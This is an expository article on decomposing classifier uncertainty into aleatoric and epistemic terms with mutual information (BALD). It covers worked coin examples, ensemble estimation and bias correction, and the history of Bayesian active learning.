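# Splitting predictive uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts with mutual information (BALD), and using it to flag unfamiliar inputs

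## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty?

A prediction can have two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when you know the right model of the world, as with the next flip of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Machine learning researchers apply the distinction to classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph, because more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A common calculation splits a classifier's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and many practitioners use the epistemic part to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data.

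### Two coins with the same forecast

A forecaster has two coins. One is fair, and the forecaster knows it. The other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and the forecaster gives each possibility a probability of one half. The forecast for the next flip is therefore 50% heads for either coin. The forecaster has nothing left to learn about the fair coin, but it could still land either way, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The uncertainty about the trick coin is entirely epistemic, because the coin can land only one way and looking at either face would tell the forecaster which.

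The difference doesn't show in the forecast because the forecast is an average. For the trick coin, it averages a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 1 and one that gives it 0, which yields 1/2. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point with a forecaster who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely and so forecasts exactly 1/2, as does someone certain that the coin is fair. If the first forecaster then sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the forecast stays at 1/2, although the standard deviation of the plausible biases has shrunk from about 0.29 to about 0.016.

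Forecasts for two flips in a row do tell the coins apart:

| Outcome of two flips | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) build a method on this observation in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. Their example is a drawing that people may read as a rabbit or as a duck. A network that gives each label 50% may have learned that people divide evenly, or it may have had too little training to settle on one answer. A forecast of one person's label is the same in both cases, but a joint forecast of two people's labels for the same drawing differs. If the drawing is ambiguous, the first label carries no information about the second, but if the network lacks data, the first label determines the second. Osband and colleagues also prove that for some decision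 problems, a predictor can score well on single labels and still lead to actions no better than random guessing, while one that scores well on joint forecasts leads to nearly optimal actions.

The source of the uncertainty doesn't matter for a bet on one flip. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often defend using a single probability on the grounds that someone who has to decide now has no use for that information. The source starts to matter when the forecaster can wait, decline or look for more information. Suppose a correct call pays one dollar, so the expected payout is 50 cents for either coin. Seeing one flip for free before betting raises the expected payout to one dollar for the trick coin but leaves it at 50 cents for the fair coin.

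Even the trick coin is subject to some dispute. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* considers a learner that has narrowed the chance of a positive label to either 0 or 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the plausible models, this learner has as much of it as possible. The learner has almost none if the term means the number of models still plausible, because only two remain. The calculation adopted in machine learning measures disagreement.

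### Where the distinction comes from

The two meanings are about as old as the mathematics of probability. In *Duality* (2006), a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability*, first published in 1975, the philosopher Ian Hacking dated the modern concept to the decade around 1660. Works from that decade include Huygens's textbook on probability, Pascal's wager and John Graunt's inferences from London's mortality records. Hacking argued that, from the start, a probability could be either a degree of belief or a frequency in the world. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* illustrates the two meanings with a die before the throw and a die that has landed under a cover. In *The History of Emergences* (2007), a review of the second edition of Hacking's book, the historian Lorraine Daston reports that Hacking's dating has met resistance. She writes that Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell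 found the ideas about evidence that Hacking placed around 1660 in ancient works on rhetoric and divination.

Machine learning took these terms from engineers, who use them to assess the risk that a structure fails. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) give a practical rule. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends on the model. They write, in a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

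Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric, and so whether an input counts as "inherently ambiguous", depends on the available measurements and the family of models. A model that contains only a fair coin's bias has to treat the flip as pure chance. A model that also contains the speed and spin of the throw could predict some flips, so part of the chance would become ignorance about mechanics. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an equivalent example for a classifier. Two classes overlap when the learner sees one measurement of each object, so some objects look irreducibly ambiguous, but a further measurement separates the classes completely. The extra measurement lowers the aleatoric uncertainty and tends to raise the epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly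 describe the split as a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen put more weight on the fact that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, as in the table of two flips. If an engineer does not know the quality of a batch of steel, the failure of one beam raises the probability that every other beam from the batch will fail. A calculation that treats the failures as independent will therefore understate the risk of losing several beams at once.

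Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the terms spread through machine learning after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017. They argue that researchers have since used the terms incoherently, applying each to several distinct mathematical quantities. Here, "epistemic uncertainty" means the idea, and "epistemic term" means the computed number.

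### From coins to classifiers

A neural network that classifies handwritten digits takes an image x and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit, that add up to 1. These probabilities form the network's predictive distribution, p(y|x,θ), where y is the label and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts. Each setting of θ is one possible model of how images relate to digits, just as "two heads" and "two tails" were possible models of the trick coin.

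Ordinary training ends with a single setting that fits the data, although many others would fit about as well. Bayesian statistics keeps all of them and gives each a weight. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which holds the weights before any data arrive, and multiplies each weight by the probability that θ gives to the training data D. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the result is the posterior, p(θ|D). For the trick coin the prior weights are 1/2 and 1/2. One flip that lands heads has probability 1 under "two heads" and 0 under "two tails", so the posterior weights are 1 and 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is gone. To predict a label, a Bayesian averages the models' predictions by their posterior weights:

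p(y|x,D) = E[p(y|x,θ)], with the expectation over θ drawn from the posterior.

This is the same averaging that gave both coins a forecast of 50%.

Shannon entropy, H[p] = −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how uncertain an outcome is, given the probability p(y) of each possible result. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, a fair coin 0.693, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten 0.325, and a choice among ten equally likely digits 2.303. Entropy depends only on the final probabilities, so the averaged forecasts for the fair coin and the trick coin both have an entropy of 0.693 nats.

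The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)], measures how far distribution p is from distribution q. It is 0 when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The divergence from the hypothesis "two heads" to the averaged 50% forecast is log 2, again 0.693 nats. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping them here makes the divergence infinite because tails has probability 50% under the forecast but 0 under the hypothesis.

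The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic term is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the aleatoric term. For the fair coin, the aleatoric term is 0.693 and the epistemic term is 0, and for the trick coin these values are reversed.

Anyone can compute the posterior for a coin by hand, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners substitute a handful of networks for the full weighted collection. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing so at prediction time, runs the same image through many times, and treats each run as a different model. Osband and colleagues accept that this can count as approximate Bayesian inference but point to later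 work showing that the approximation can be very poor. A deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of several networks that start from different random parameters and train on the same data. Each member needs its own full training run, and in practice an ensemble often has ten or fewer. Whatever the method, the epistemic term measures disagreement among the networks trained or sampled, so any failure of that small group to represent the posterior affects it.

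### What practitioners hope the two terms will do

Suppose a hospital runs a digit classifier. It sometimes receives a smudged figure that could be a 4 or a 9, and sometimes, because of an error upstream, a photograph of a shoe. The smudged figure is an in-distribution input, which means it comes from the same source as the training data. The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means it comes from another source. It is far OOD because it plainly does not resemble a digit; a handwritten letter would be near OOD. The classifier has to spread its probability over the ten digits in every case, and its prediction may be uncertain for both images. The right responses differ, because someone can ask the writer about the smudged figure or accept the ambiguity, while the shoe should never have reached the classifier.

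The hope is that the smudge will behave like the fair coin and the shoe like the trick coin:

| Input | What the individual networks predict | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean 7 | all confident of 7 | low | low |
| smudged 4 or 9 | each about half 4, half 9 | high | low |
| photograph of a shoe | each confident, of different digits | low | high |

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues built a test set for almost exactly this case in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). Their Dirty-MNIST adds ambiguous digits to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), the ambiguous images come from a generative network that blends its internal codes for two different digits. The classifier trains on clean and ambiguous digits together and is then shown Fashion-MNIST, a set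 of small pictures of clothing and shoes. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) uses the same images to test compressed Bayesian networks and describes the ideal result as a scatter plot of the two kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguous digits would have aleatoric uncertainty but almost no mutual information (the epistemic term), clothing would have mutual information but almost no aleatoric uncertainty, and clean digits would be near zero on both axes.

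Researchers usually evaluate a score on such a test by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen shoe above a randomly chosen digit. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks images, so it doesn't determine what threshold to use for flagging them. Its value also depends heavily on which unfamiliar images are used in the test.

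Mukhoti and colleagues found that a single network's entropy on an OOD input can be low, high or anything in between, depending on the training run. One network's entropy is therefore unreliable for flagging such inputs, but if each network's answer is arbitrary, several networks should disagree on an input like the shoe. Mukhoti and colleagues saw this in a small one-dimensional problem with five networks. The epistemic term rose only in the region without training data, while the entropy of the averaged prediction rose both there and where the classes overlapped.

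The low aleatoric term for the shoe is less trustworthy than it appears in the table. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only in-distribution, because it describes how often each label occurs for a given input, and an input that never occurs has no such frequencies. Since no digit is the right label for a shoe, the average entropy has no correct value there.

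Kendall and Gal stated in 2017, as a general rule, that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider this rule a misleading implication of the usual account. The definition of the epistemic term does not include distance from the training data. If networks trained on digits agree about digits, the term rises for an image of a shoe only if they disagree about the shoe, and whether they do depends on the networks.

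## How does the entropy decomposition split a prediction's uncertainty?

For an input x, the decomposition is

H[y|x,D] = E H[p(y|x,θ)] + I(y;θ|x,D).

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The right side is the sum of the aleatoric term and the epistemic term. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label y and the choice of model θ, which is the average amount the label's entropy would drop if the forecaster learned which model was right. That knowledge would remove all the uncertainty for the trick coin but none for the fair coin.

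### Deriving the identity

Imagine drawing a label in two stages. First draw a model θ from the posterior, then draw a label y from that model's prediction. The mutual information compares the probability of the label under the drawn model with its probability under the averaged prediction:

I(y;θ|x,D) = E Σ p(y|x,θ) log [p(y|x,θ) / p(y|x,D)],

where the expectation runs over models and the sum over labels. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the expression splits into two pieces.

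The first piece is E Σ p(y|x,θ) log p(y|x,θ). For each model, the sum is the negative of that model's entropy, so its average over models is the negative of the aleatoric term.

The second piece is −E Σ p(y|x,θ) log p(y|x,D). The logarithm does not contain θ, so the expectation applies only to p(y|x,θ), whose average over the posterior is p(y|x,D). The piece therefore equals −Σ p(y|x,D) log p(y|x,D), which is the total uncertainty.

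The mutual information is therefore the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric term, so the total decomposes into the sum of the two. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the difference and interpreted a high value as disagreement among models that are individually confident but whose average prediction is uncertain.

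The inner sum of the starting expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from one model's prediction to the averaged prediction, so the epistemic term measures disagreement as the models' average divergence from that averaged prediction. This is also called the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the models' predictions. It stays finite even when two models put all their probability on different labels, because any label with nonzero probability under one model also has nonzero probability in the averaged prediction.

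A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so neither is the epistemic term. This follows from the fact that log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) gives Σ p(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ [q(y) − p(y)]. The left side is minus the divergence, and the right side is at most 0 because the probabilities in q add up to at most 1 over the labels that p allows. The divergence is 0 only if p and q are the same, so the epistemic term is 0 only if every plausible model makes the same prediction for x. The models can still differ by any amount on other inputs.

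Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that, with C classes and M equally weighted models, the epistemic term cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of C and M. Knowing the model cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there was, which is at most log C. Because mutual information is symmetric, the epistemic term is also the uncertainty about which model produced the label that seeing the label removes, and this is at most log M.

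Five networks that classify digits can therefore reach an epistemic term of at most log 5, or 1.609 nats. They reach it if each is certain of a different digit. Five networks that choose among a thousand classes have the same limit, so the largest possible score depends on the size of the ensemble as well as on the problem. (A finite ensemble also restricts which combinations of the two terms can occur.)

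### Worked examples with two models

Each row below has two equally weighted models and two classes. All values are in nats.

| First model | Second model | Total | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in the first two rows, so their total uncertainty is the same. When the models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an entropy of 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for the epistemic term. The divergence formula gives the same answer. For the first model it is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368, and by symmetry the second model gives the same value.

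Models can disagree even when they rank the same label first. If one predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.6, 0.4), both give the first class the higher probability, but the epistemic term is still 0.063, which is the total of 0.562 minus the aleatoric term of 0.499.

The most worrying case is the last row of the table, where both models give 99% to the first class. Total uncertainty is low and the epistemic term is 0 even if both models are wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the true label. If two digit classifiers both give 99% to "4" for an image of a 9, the uncertainty values are the same as when they both give 99% to "4" for an image of a 4.

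*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) adds a third term for the missing part, called grounding. It is the divergence from the averaged prediction to the true distribution of labels. For the last row, it is 0 if the first class occurs 99% of the time for such inputs, and 4.5 nats if the second class does. The other two terms are the same in both cases. Nobody can compute the grounding term from the models alone, because it requires the true distribution.

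### How the terms change as data arrive

Now return to the forecaster who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, which amounts to a uniform prior over infinitely many models. After some flips, the posterior is a Beta distribution, the two-class case of the Dirichlet distribution. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use a closed formula for the mutual information under a Dirichlet distribution, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) derives it as

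I = −Σ (α_k/α_0) [log(α_k/α_0) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(α_0 + 1)].

For the coin, α_k is the number of times side k has come up plus 1, α_0 is the sum of the two α_k values, and ψ is the digamma function. The difference between two values of ψ at whole numbers is a sum of fractions, so if heads and tails have each come up a − 1 times, the aleatoric term is 1/(a+1) + 1/(a+2) + … + 1/(2a). Before any flips, a is 1 and the sum is 1/2. After four heads and four tails, a is 5 and the sum is 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10, or 0.646.

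| Flips seen | Forecast of heads | Total | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 4 heads, 4 tails | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.048 |
| 49 heads, 49 tails | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

Over the 98 flips, total uncertainty doesn't change, while the epistemic term shrinks by a factor of almost 40.

The aleatoric term rises by the same amount, although the coin hasn't changed. At the start, the term averages over every possible coin, including heavily biased ones with little entropy, which the flips then rule out. So the aleatoric term is an estimate that depends on the posterior, and with little data it can be far from the coin's true entropy.

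The total stays constant here only because the flips were split evenly between heads and tails. After eight heads in a row, the forecast is 0.9 and total uncertainty has fallen to 0.325. The aleatoric term is 0.283, and the epistemic term is 0.042, close to its value after four heads and four tails.

### Predicting a number instead of a label

Some models predict a number, such as the distance to an object in a photograph. The prediction is then a probability density over possible values. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways to split its uncertainty. One keeps the entropy identity and replaces Shannon entropy with differential entropy, −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy. The other measures uncertainty by variance and uses the law of total variance:

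Var(y|x,D) = E[Var(y|x,θ)] + Var(E[y|x,θ]).

The aleatoric part is the average variance the models predict, and the epistemic part is the variance of their mean predictions. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, compute both parts by repeatedly running a network that outputs a mean and a variance, with dropout on. If two runs predict mean distances of 10 and 14 metres to an object, each with a variance of 1 square metre, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5.

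Differential entropy is harder to interpret because it can be negative. The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is ½ log(2πeσ²), which is below 0 when σ is less than about 0.242. Differential entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. Changing from metres to millimetres adds log 1000, or 6.9 nats, to both the total and the aleatoric term. This amount cancels when the aleatoric term is subtracted from the total, so the epistemic term doesn't change. The epistemic term is also never negative. A negative aleatoric term therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, and a value of 0 for either the aleatoric term or the total doesn't mean there is no uncertainty.

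The two splits can give different pictures of how much the networks disagree, because epistemic variance keeps growing as their predictions move apart, while mutual information levels off. Suppose one network predicts 10 metres and another 30, each with a variance of 1. The epistemic variance is 100. The mutual information is almost exactly log 2, because a measured distance would reveal which of the two networks was right. If the second network predicts 50 metres instead, the epistemic variance rises to 400 and the mutual information remains almost exactly log 2.

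Variance can also miss disagreement between models. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, point out that two models can agree on the mean and variance but disagree about which values are likely. For example, one model might predict a single hump around 0 and another two narrow humps near −1 and +1. If their means match, the epistemic variance is 0 but the mutual information is positive.

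The mutual information is hard to compute for such models because the average of several normal distributions is a mixture, and the entropy of a mixture has no closed formula. Depeweg and colleagues draw many outputs from the model and estimate the entropies from the distances between neighbouring samples, which they say becomes difficult in high dimensions. Guilhoto and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on the mutual information by subtracting upper bounds on the individual models' entropies from a lower bound on the mixture's entropy.

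Replacing the mixture with one normal distribution overestimates the mutual information, sometimes by a lot, because the members' average divergence from any distribution other than the true mixture is larger than the mutual information. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) makes this replacement for ensembles, using a normal distribution with the members' average mean and average variance. For the networks at 10 and 30 metres, this gives 50 nats instead of the true 0.693.

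### How mutual information relates to variance

Alamri and colleagues derive both the variance split and the entropy split from the law of total variance, using a different measure of distance for each. Squared distance gives the variance split, and for labels, the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the entropy split. In the entropy split, the epistemic term is the variance between models and the aleatoric term is the variance within them.

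Both splits therefore work for a classifier too. For the models that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variance of a label coded as 0 or 1 is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. The epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% in the entropy split. Neither percentage is more correct, which is a reason not to read much into claims about what fraction of a model's uncertainty is epistemic.

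When the models differ only a little, a short formula connects the two measures. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, obtain it by approximating each model's entropy near the averaged prediction with a quadratic. The linear part disappears because the models' deviations from their mean average out to zero. The second derivative of −p log p is −1/p, which leaves

I(y;θ|x,D) ≈ ½ Σ Var(p_k) / mean(p_k),

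where p_k is the probability of class k and the variance and mean are over models. (Toure and Stephens use the separate pieces of the sum as scores for individual classes.) With two classes the right side is Var(p)/[2μ(1 − μ)], where μ is the mean probability of either class.

Dividing the variance by the mean makes a given spread add more to the epistemic term when a class has a low mean probability. If two models give a class probabilities of 45% and 55%, the epistemic term is 0.005. If they give it 5% and 15%, the variance is the same but the term is 0.014, almost three times as large.

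For the coin with a uniform prior, the formula gives 0.167 before any flips, 0.045 after 8 and 0.00495 after 98, compared with exact values of 0.193, 0.048 and 0.00498. It is least accurate when the disagreement is greatest. For the trick coin, it gives 0.5 instead of 0.693. Toure and Stephens suggest comparing the variance term with the next term in the expansion, which depends on how skewed the models' probabilities are. In their experiments, they treat a class's score as unreliable if the ratio of the next term to the variance term is above 0.3. For two classes, Alamri and colleagues prove that the mutual information is always at least twice the variance, so the variance can't be large while the epistemic term is close to 0.

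The formula also explains how quickly the epistemic term falls. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n grows, assuming that the family of models contains the truth and that the posterior settles into a normal distribution around it. They note that David MacKay had given the two-class expression in 1992. For a coin with bias p, the variance of the estimated bias is about p(1 − p)/n. The formula divides this by 2p(1 − p), so the epistemic term is about 1/(2n) whatever the bias, or roughly 0.0005 after 1,000 flips.

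### Computing the terms from sampled models

For a classifier with M sampled models, such as the members of a deep ensemble or repeated runs with dropout, the calculation takes a few lines:

1. Run the input x through each model to get its class probabilities, p_1 to p_M.
2. Average them class by class to get the mean prediction.
3. Compute the entropy of the mean prediction. This is the total uncertainty.
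4. Compute the entropy of each p_m and average the results. This is the aleatoric term.
5. Subtract the aleatoric term from the total to get the epistemic term.

Step 2 has to average the probabilities, not the raw scores that a neural network converts into probabilities, because the identity doesn't hold if the scores are averaged. For example, with predictions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5), averaging the scores gives a "total" entropy of 0.306. This is less than the aleatoric term of 0.375, so the epistemic term comes out negative. Averaging the probabilities gives a total of 0.568.

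With few models, the epistemic estimate is too low on average, even if each model is a fair draw from the posterior. With M = 1 it is always 0, because the single model's prediction is also the mean prediction. Christensen and colleagues prove that the average shortfall equals the expected divergence from the mean prediction of the M sampled models to the mean prediction over the whole posterior. The aleatoric estimate doesn't have this bias, because it is an ordinary average over the models.

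For the coin with a uniform prior, the true epistemic term before any flips is 0.193. Two sampled coins give 0.102 on average, five give 0.159 and ten give 0.176. The shortfall is roughly 1/M of the true value, and the variance formula gives the same fraction whenever the disagreement is small. Scores from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

The effect can be hard to see in practice. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) varied the number of ensemble members from 2 to 50 on a tabular classification task and found the estimates fairly stable. The 1/M rule suggests a larger change, though the absolute change is small wherever the members barely disagree.

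Christensen and colleagues correct for the bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical method that recomputes the estimate with each model left out in turn. The corrected value is M times the original estimate minus (M − 1) times the average of the leave-one-out estimates. The correction doesn't require running the networks again. With two models, each leave-one-out estimate is 0, so the correction doubles the score. For the coin, this gives 0.205 on average, much closer to 0.193 than before. But for the models that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it gives 0.736, which is above log 2, the maximum possible for two classes.

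## Why was the mutual information first used to choose which data to label?

Labels often cost more than the inputs they describe. A hospital can collect thousands of scans cheaply but has to pay a radiologist to read each one. In active learning, a program therefore chooses which unlabelled inputs a person should label next. Researchers first used the mutual information to make this choice because it equals how much an input's label will reveal, on average, about which model is right.

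### The information in an experiment

Statisticians faced the same choice with experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's entropy to measure how much an experiment teaches. The experimenter starts with a distribution over the parameters, sees the result and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The information gained is the fall in the distribution's entropy. Nobody knows the result in advance, so a designer who is comparing experiments averages the fall over the possible results:

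H[θ|D] − E H[θ|y,x,D],

where x is the experiment, y is its result and the expectation runs over results as the current models predict them. Lindley applied the measure to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision.

David MacKay applied the idea to machine learning in 1992 in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, where the "experiment" is a request for a label or measurement. MacKay derived three criteria that differ in what the learner is trying to gain information about. One was Lindley's, which measures information about the parameters. Another measures the average information about predictions at a fixed set of inputs, and it received little attention for decades. MacKay also warned that all the criteria assume the correct hypothesis is among those considered, and that this may be their main weakness. If every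 available model is wrong, a label can still make the posterior settle on one of them, and that counts as information gained under the formula.

Researchers in statistics, computer vision and machine learning had already used the objective when the statistician Paninski adopted it in 2005.

### Query by committee

Also in 1992, *Query by Committee*, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, proposed a way to find informative inputs to label without calculating any entropy. The method trains an even number of models on the same data, each drawn at random from those that fit the data perfectly. The next input to label is one that half of the models put in one class and half in the other.

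Their simplest example is a guessing game. A teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. If the learner names numbers at random, most soon fall outside the range still in doubt, and the answers to those reveal nothing. If the learner always names the midpoint of that range, each answer halves it and provides one bit (0.693 nats) of information. After ten questions, the chance that the learner misjudges a new number is 0.056 on average with random guesses and 0.0003 with halving.

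For most real models nobody can calculate which question halves the set of surviving hypotheses, but an evenly split committee is a sign that a question comes close. Seung and colleagues found that in this game and in a simple linear classifier, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions when the committee chooses them, but only roughly as one over that number when they are chosen at random. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that the exponential fall follows whenever the questions chosen by a committee of two each yield at least some fixed amount of information. A practical drawback is that the learner must screen random inputs until one splits the committee, which takes longer as the models improve.

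The link between a split vote and information depends on the labels being free of noise. In both examples, the right model predicts every label with certainty, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the label's entire entropy is information about the model. If labels are noisy, an input can split the votes because its label is close to a coin flip.

A committee can also disagree about an input that hardly matters, such as a document unlike any other in the collection. In 1998, McCallum and Nigam's *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* used the unlabelled documents to estimate how typical each candidate was, and factored this into the choice. Their method needed fewer than two-thirds as many labelled documents as earlier committee methods. By 2005, researchers were measuring a committee's disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence of its members' predicted probabilities,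 which is the same quantity as the epistemic term.

### Computing the gain from the labels' entropy

Lindley's formula is hard to use directly because it requires the entropy of a distribution over parameters, which may number in the millions. It also requires computing a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate. With 10,000 unlabelled images and ten classes, choosing one image would take 100,000 updates. Earlier methods approximated the posterior with a normal distribution or worked in only a few dimensions.

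Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems with a rearrangement. The expected fall in the entropy of the parameters is the mutual information between the parameters and the label, and mutual information is symmetric. Both sides of the equation

H[θ|D] − E H[θ|y,x,D] = H[y|x,D] − E H[p(y|x,θ)]

equal the entropy of the parameters plus the entropy of the label minus the entropy of the pair. So the amount the label will reveal about the model is the amount the model would reveal about the label. The right side is the epistemic term. It contains only entropies of labels, and its expectation runs over the current posterior, so one posterior serves for all 10,000 images.

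The two calculations give the same result for the coin with a uniform prior. A uniform density over the possible biases has a differential entropy of 0. After one flip, the density is 2p if the coin landed heads and 2(1 − p) if it landed tails, and both have a differential entropy of −0.193 nats. The expected fall is therefore 0.193 nats, which equals the epistemic term before any flips.

Houlsby and colleagues called the right side Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Maximising it picks one input at a time. Finding the best set of inputs is computationally intractable, but choosing them one at a time can do nearly as well.

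### The formula for a Gaussian process

The main application in the BALD paper was a classifier built on a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. The parameter θ is then a function f, and because a function has infinitely many values, the entropy of the parameters isn't well defined. The entropy of the label still is, because the label has only two possible values.

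The classifier converts f(x) into a probability with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A value of 0 gives the first class a probability of 50%, and a value of 2 gives it 98%. The exact posterior is intractable, so standard methods approximate it by a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ² for the value of f at x. The BALD score is then

h(Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1))) − C exp(−μ²/[2(σ² + C²)]) / √(σ² + C²),

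where h is the entropy of a two-way choice in bits and C = √(π log 2 / 2), or about 1.04. The first part is the total uncertainty. Averaging Φ over the plausible values of f gives the probability inside h, and a larger σ² pulls that probability towards one half. The second part is the aleatoric term. It comes from replacing the entropy h(Φ(f)), whose average has no closed form, with a bell-shaped curve that is never more than 0.003 bits away from it.

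| μ | σ² | Total (bits) | Aleatoric term (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.329 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.397 | 0.277 | 0.120 |

The forecast is 50% in the first three rows. In the first row, the label is known to be a coin flip, so requesting it would be a waste. In the third, the value of f at that point is almost completely uncertain, so a label would help a lot.

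On a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information the learner loses when it chooses its next input with these approximations instead of extensive simulation. The bell-shaped curve caused a loss of 0.16%. The approximate posterior caused a much larger loss, 7.5% with expectation propagation, the method they adopted, and about 41% with the simpler Laplace method.

### Noisy points at the decision boundary

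An older method, maximum entropy sampling, chooses the input whose label has the highest total uncertainty. Its designers intended it for predicting numbers when the amount of noise is the same for every input. The aleatoric term is then constant, so subtracting it from the total wouldn't change the ranking. In classification, the noise varies from input to input, so subtracting it can change the ranking.

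Suppose two models both predict (0.5, 0.5) for one input. For a second input, one model predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.6, 0.4). The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats for the first input and 0.562 for the second, so maximum entropy sampling selects the first. The BALD scores are 0 and 0.063, so BALD selects the second.

Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset around this case, with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did badly because it kept choosing points from the block, which no number of labels would have made predictable. Query by committee also failed there, because a model that gives a class 51% casts the same vote as one that gives it 99%, which hides the models' agreement that the points are noisy. BALD avoids the block once the models agree that its labels are random. Until then, the points can still have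 a positive score, which is appropriate because it takes a few labels to learn that they are noisy.

A second artificial dataset had a block of uninformative points far from the boundary, and a third had the classes in a checkerboard pattern with no noise. On the third dataset, maximum entropy sampling and BALD were equivalent, as the formula implies when the aleatoric term is 0.

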